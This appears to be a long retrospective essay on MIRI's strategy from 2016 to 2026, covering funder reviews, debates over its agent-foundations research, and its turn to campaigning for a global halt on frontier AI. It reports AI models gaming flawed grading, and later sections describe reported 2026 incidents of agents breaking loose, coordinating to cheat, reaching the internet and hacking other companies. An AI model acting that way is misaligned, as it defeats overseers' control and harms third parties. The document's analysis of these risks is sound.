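The funder was still sceptical, and its advisers' opinions still counted against the research on balance. But it now thought there was much better support for a narrower claim, that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a coherent reason for a funder willing to back long shots to give more. It was also a lot to base on one person's review, after twelve reviewers had left the funder unconvinced the year before. When a critic asked to see the reasoning, the funder replied that it didn't have permission to share it or the reviewer's name. So the best evidence that a strong outsider could come to value MIRI's work is a review that the public has never read. Lewis had been too confident, but the bet was about the funder's opinion, and the funder did not say that MIRI had been right.

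The later grants are even weaker evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), its notice of a two-year grant that eventually came to $2,652,500, that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for a grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. MIRI (2020) announced this as its largest grant to date and expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The four grants add up to about $14.6 million, but the funder's published opinion of the research hardly changed after 2017. By the time of the last two grants, MIRI was keeping much of its new work private, so outsiders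 could not check whether the case for funding it had improved.

### Dewey's case against HRAD, and Soares's reply

In the summer of 2017, Dewey explained the funder's doubts more fully in a personal assessment on the EA Forum. He began with the best argument for HRAD he could construct. It held that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that past some point people will no longer be able to intervene. Designers without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out the account first. Dewey and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write more detailed versions, but none had seemed both persuasive and faithful to what MIRI believed.

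He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings gave no grounds for confidence. But he doubted that HRAD would provide those grounds. He could not find any case of someone using a complete formal description of ideal reasoning to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI came closest, but he could say only that two accomplished researchers had found it inspiring. He also thought that a promising theory would have won over more AI researchers. He knew this second argument could mislead, since he considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he knew philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously and rated it highly, and he knew of no similar group for HRAD.

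Because of these doubts, he gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research.

Dewey mainly had in mind what he called learning to reason from humans, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of, so a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system would also check with people in unfamiliar situations. It would not need a perfect model of human wishes, because even a rough one would rule out killing the user, and a system that was roughly right would ask before acting and let people correct it. If this approach had a deep flaw that only HRAD could repair, Dewey thought there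 was a good chance that earlier, weaker systems would reveal it.

Even at 10%, he wanted the funder to support some HRAD work, because hardly anyone else would. He thought MIRI was about the right size for that and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but changed the part about small mistakes. He meant early design choices that make a system very hard to align later, and compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He didn't expect most flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought a careful team that failed would probably either be unable to build AGI or see clearly that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already had. He considered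 Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents because their theories gave engineers the right concepts to work with.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection, that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. For example, if human overseers rejected every powerful technique they considered dangerous, their system might lose to a rival that used those techniques. Dai also noticed that all four of the funder's advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and so might share a blind spot. Christiano put the odds that his approach could work at only "something like 50-50", and understood MIRI's view to be "obviously not".

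### The arguments in the light of 2026

Soares had guessed in 2016 that two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reasoned, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of system came first. Neither side expected the systems' builders to have that understanding.

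The hope has failed so far. Deep learning has prevailed, and the advisers had been surest that agent foundations would not help in that case. As Dewey expected, nobody appears to have used HRAD to design or repair a leading AI system. A few mathematicians with a budget of $2 million a year were perhaps never likely to redirect a whole field, but MIRI had asked for donations partly on the grounds that they might.

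Soares's pessimism has held up better. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to develop, became a standard part of building AI systems. This counts in Dewey's favour, but the training is only a partial version of Christiano's proposal. Developers largely reward finished answers and completed tasks, not each step of the reasoning, so a harmful decision does not have to pass through a series of steps that people have approved.

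Training on human feedback is also still unreliable. It rewards a model for high scores, which the model can sometimes get by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing what people want. Dewey had halved his estimate for HRAD because he expected other research to make it largely unnecessary, an expectation that now looks too optimistic.

This doesn't mean HRAD would have worked. Models that game their grades do so because people cannot judge the work well enough, and it is hard to see how a theory of ideal reasoning would fix that. Dewey was also right that weaker systems would reveal serious problems early. Soares described a team that can see its system is misaligned but cannot fix it, which is uncomfortably close to the situation in 2026. He expected such a team to realise that deploying the system was a very bad idea, but companies have released theirs anyway.

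## The strategy stated in 2016 and MIRI's later changes of course

### Odds, allies and reasons to give up

One person in the AMA had asked two years earlier why MIRI thought it had a "medium" probability of success, and now wanted an update. Soares thought the word came from old discussions about lottery-sized chances, in which 1% or 10% counted as medium because it was large enough to plan around. He took success to mean that the first AGI designs would be easy to align. He did not think MIRI's odds of achieving this were "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1%. He guessed that humanity's chances were fairly low, with wide error bars. Hardly any outcome could refute these estimates, but Soares seems to have believed them. In October 2026, Tech Times reported in *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade.

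Someone else asked what would make the staff give up on MIRI. Soares said he might if he became convinced that academia and industry would do all the important alignment research anyway, or if he learned that MIRI's research path was doomed and that its staff's skills were not worth redirecting to anything else. Benson-Tilsen said he would probably do something different if steering academia and industry towards alignment looked too hard, MIRI's own research was going too slowly, and game-changing AI seemed close enough.

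Bensinger estimated that MIRI did six hours of research for every hour of outreach. He said that total outreach was probably rising, but research was growing faster. MIRI now spent more of its outreach time talking to AI groups and less on spreading basic ideas among intellectuals and futurists, because researchers at places such as OpenAI, Google and Oxford were often better placed to persuade sceptics.

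OpenAI was less than a year old, and Bensinger described its staff as collaborators. He classed it with DeepMind as mainly a developer of more capable AI, but one unusually interested in long-term safety. He hoped that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, might mediate between the leading research groups. He also warned that another leading group made an arms race more likely, and that more money for AI research would bring AGI sooner. Later events have fit the warning much better than the hope. MIRI (2025) accused the leading AI companies, a group that includes OpenAI, of rushing to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

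Bourgon was the most optimistic that day. Someone asked whether MIRI, if it found the right method, would send it to every developer, build an AI itself or ask governments to make the method law. Bourgon answered that most of the leading teams were fairly safety-conscious and would eagerly adopt alignment tools if an expert could easily see they were useful. "AI scientists tend to be reasonable people", he wrote. A law requiring every AGI to be built a certain way did not seem feasible to him. He also cautioned that a design for an alignable system might help someone build a system that could not be aligned, so MIRI might have to be careful with its results.

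Nobody has tested Bourgon's prediction, because nobody has produced such tools. Later events cast doubt on his belief that the leading teams were safety-conscious. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. According to the piece, OpenAI began to admit this only at the end of July, and the full extent became known in August.

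Nobody in MIRI's thread answered the three questions about AGI in five years, AGI in one year, and deliberate misuse. The staff may have run out of time. But the two questions about timing were awkward for MIRI because it planned to do slow basic research, and a plan for AGI arriving that soon would have to be something other than more research.

### Private research, 2017 to 2020

MIRI first changed course within six months. By April 2017 its staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner, partly because DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had overtaken the best human players without a conceptual breakthrough. MIRI decided to spend the year exploring some very preliminary research directions and to keep that work private until at least late 2017. It was unsure whether the results would also help people build more capable AI. If they did, publishing them might bring AGI closer and leave less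 time for alignment. Keeping everything private also meant researchers didn't have to weigh that risk for each new result.

In 2018 MIRI made this its normal practice, under a policy it called "nondisclosed by default". New results stayed private unless there was a reason to publish them. Soares (2018) described the aim of the research as "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten, he could not think coherently about how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, or what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of that equation, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had worked out the right concepts and he could learn them.

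Soares thought that everyone, himself included, was still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a task. He compared AI development to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and eventually produced intelligent brains. People now pursue things that used to go along with reproduction, rather than reproduction itself, so they eat ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, AI developers select systems for how well they score on some measure. They can do this without understanding what they are producing, and might end up with a very capable system that pursues a different goal from the one they selected for.

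The agent foundations work continued alongside the new research, which involved writing software to test ideas. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each improve the score slightly. Soares wanted an alternative that applied as widely but was transparent from the start. He believed good engineers could now speed up MIRI's research, whereas previously only a rare kind of mathematician could.

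Soares admitted that the case for this work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He also thought people who were not excited about logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. He was hopeful, though, and wrote that nobody on the team expected the research "to die soon".

In December 2020 he wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI's spending peaked in 2020 at $7.7 million, more than four times its 2016 budget.

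Soares was not talking about the two agendas of 2016. MIRI had already cut back the machine-learning agenda in 2017, and it continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. It came closer to judging agent foundations in a later strategy update, which said that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed (MIRI, 2024).

The secrecy makes the failure hard to learn from, because outsiders cannot tell which ideas failed or whether keeping them private prevented any harm. When MIRI (2025) appealed for donations on the EA Forum, one reader asked for a list of its outputs and their costs over the last several years. The reader accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but thought MIRI could at least say how many hours it had spent on them and whether they were still going. That request seems reasonable, since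 MIRI was asking the public for money.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) calls the announcement "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. In the AMA, Soares had told a worried questioner not to take the staff's personal posts as MIRI's position. Yudkowsky's April post made that distinction harder to maintain, and two years later a reader was still citing it as a reason to distrust MIRI's public statements.

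MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, partly because it had even less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, which most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away.

The other reason was that the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most-viewed page for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that the article prompted some concerned questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

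Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI in November 2023. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still described MIRI as a research nonprofit studying the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In early 2024, Bourgon wrote on the EA Forum that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

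The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent disaster.

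This in effect answered the three questions from 2016. If AGI is a few years away and nobody knows how to align it, MIRI's plan is to persuade governments to stop its development. The halt is also meant to keep AGI from people who would misuse it.

Bourgon's 2016 remark about law is consistent with the new plan. He had doubted that governments could require developers to build AGI in a certain way. Such a law needs an approved method, which nobody has, and officials who can tell whether a developer has followed it. An agreement to stop needs neither, though governments would still have to detect secret training runs, probably by tracking the specialised chips they use in large numbers. MIRI did change its mind about politics. It acknowledged that such an agreement would obviously be hard to reach and enforce, and that until recently it had put much more hope in a technical solution.

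The change also fits what the staff had said about giving up. By 2023 MIRI thought that alignment research was going too slowly, that the rest of the field was mostly working on the wrong problems, and that AGI might be only a few years away. These were more or less Benson-Tilsen's conditions for doing something different. Soares's second condition was only half met, because MIRI found another use for its people. People who donated in 2016 because of those answers had little reason to complain that MIRI had ignored what it said, although the new work was a return to the public outreach it had cut back in 2013.

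### Objections to the change

Many replies to Bourgon's post were enthusiastic. The most serious objection came from a reader who predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another reader asked how an institute built for basic research could be confident of influencing policy.

Someone at MIRI made a related argument in a footnote to the post. They agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was best at research. They thought regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies still needed solid technical evidence, ideally from experiments. They expected more from persuading those companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation over the next one to three years. Almost three years later, no government has agreed to a halt, so their doubts about quick success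 were justified.

In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant. A reader commenting on that month's newsletter (MIRI, 2024) objected that the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on problems it thought someone had to solve. A reply pointed out that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research.

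Bourgon's post also reported a more radical answer from Yudkowsky and Soares. They believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. Humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. But one commenter pointed out that copying minds seems to be many decades away. A halt would have to last that long, which makes the political task much harder than buying a few years for researchers.

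The prediction about technical research is harder to check. AI companies and government institutes employ many more alignment researchers than MIRI ever did, and there is little sign that MIRI's change of strategy discouraged them. The change mainly hurt the work that only MIRI had been willing to fund.

### The book and the call for a halt

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The argument builds on Soares's worry of 2018. Because developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, they cannot be sure what goals the systems will end up with. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said the book had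 influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty to accompany the book and then developed it into a fuller international agreement. The team also compared four ways governments might respond to increasingly capable AI. According to *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI considered all of them except a global halt unacceptably dangerous.

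Kraus's title sums up one criticism, that the book treats unsettled questions as settled. The AI startup Mechanize attacked the argument as unfalsifiable in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. This objection has some merit, because the disaster is supposed to happen once AI is far more capable than people. Good behaviour from weaker systems is therefore only weak evidence against the theory, and the decisive test would come too late to be useful.

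But one of the argument's claims, that developers cannot reliably control what their training produces, can be tested earlier, and the events of 2026 support it. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of OpenAI's agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. This evidence falls far short of showing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

### MIRI in late 2026

By late 2026 MIRI was mainly a communications and policy organisation. Of the five people who answered questions in 2016, Bourgon is now chief executive, Soares is president, and Bensinger co-writes MIRI's public updates. At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to expand it. MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research. It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach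 and $2.3 million for research, a category that now included most of its governance work. Outreach has clearly grown from a small share of MIRI's work to the largest part, although Bensinger's 2016 estimate was of hours rather than spending, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Donors have supported the new strategy. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, a record for MIRI but well short of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. His gift is weak evidence about the research that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, since MIRI now does very little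 of it.

In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel with daily news and commentary. It also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, which MIRI hopes will draw in readers who then take an interest in extinction risk. The governance team wrote six papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. MIRI also published an article in *The Hill* urging the US government to lead a global halt, and compiled statements by officials and other prominent figures in China as evidence that China might cooperate.

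MIRI (2024) wrote in *The Problem*, its standing statement of its views, that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. In autumn 2026 MIRI wrote that a global conversation about AI had begun, citing incidents with rogue AI systems and calls for a possible slowdown from AI company heads and more than a thousand employees. It is hard to say how much MIRI did to start this conversation, because the incidents would have alarmed people anyway.

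A slowdown is also much less than MIRI is asking for. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers in 2016, now runs Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. But in November Amodei wrote that actually stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

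The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed the next day. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Unlike MIRI, he also had a plan in case negotiations failed. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.
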